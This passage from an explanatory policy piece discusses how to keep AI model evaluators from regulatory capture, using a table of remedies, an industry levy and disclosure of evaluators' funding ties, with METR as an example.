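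Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape a rule to serve themselves at the public's expense. They can make the rule too weak, as the rating agencies' customers did by paying for ratings, or use it to exclude competitors, as the carmakers did. Some remedies help with both problems, though people who fear a catastrophe worry more about weak rules and people who think the danger is exaggerated worry more about exclusion.

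| Remedy | How it reduces capture | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government publishes the criteria for evaluators | Any qualified organisation can apply, and incumbents cannot choose lenient judges | The government needs expertise and may favour its friends |
| A public body pays and assigns evaluators | Evaluators don't lose business by reporting bad news | Developers still control access to their models |
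| Small firms are exempt | A new company avoids large fixed costs | A small team can build a dangerous model |
| An antitrust exemption covers only information about threats | Companies can share warnings without agreeing on prices or release dates | It does not permit a joint slowdown, even if one is needed |

The FRONTIER Act's licences for evaluators would work only if the government could tell good evaluators from bad ones. The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre would probably need much more money and staff to do that.

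Payment is the easier problem to fix. Under Anthropic's draft bill, laboratories might pay the evaluators' salaries, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The White House commitments also let each company hire its own auditor. Under a levy, industry would still bear the cost, as Hassabis suggests, but developers would lose their power over evaluators because they would not choose who tested their models. If a public body raised $100 million in proportion to AI spending, a developer with 40% of that spending would pay $40 million, and one with 0.1% would pay $100,000.

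Evaluators also need protection from less obvious pressure. METR, for example, accepted free use of OpenAI's models while investigating the company's agents. The American Conservative reports that METR also receives some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Neither fact shows that METR's findings are wrong. To reduce such pressure, a public fund could pay for evaluators' computing time, and a rule could require them to disclose these connections.

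A levy would also make it safer to exempt small firms. The fund could pay for a basic test of any model that seemed likely to have dangerous abilities, whatever the developer's revenue. A small developer's model would still be tested, but the developer would not face the $20 million bill in the earlier example, and large developers could not use the cost of testing to keep small ones out of the market.
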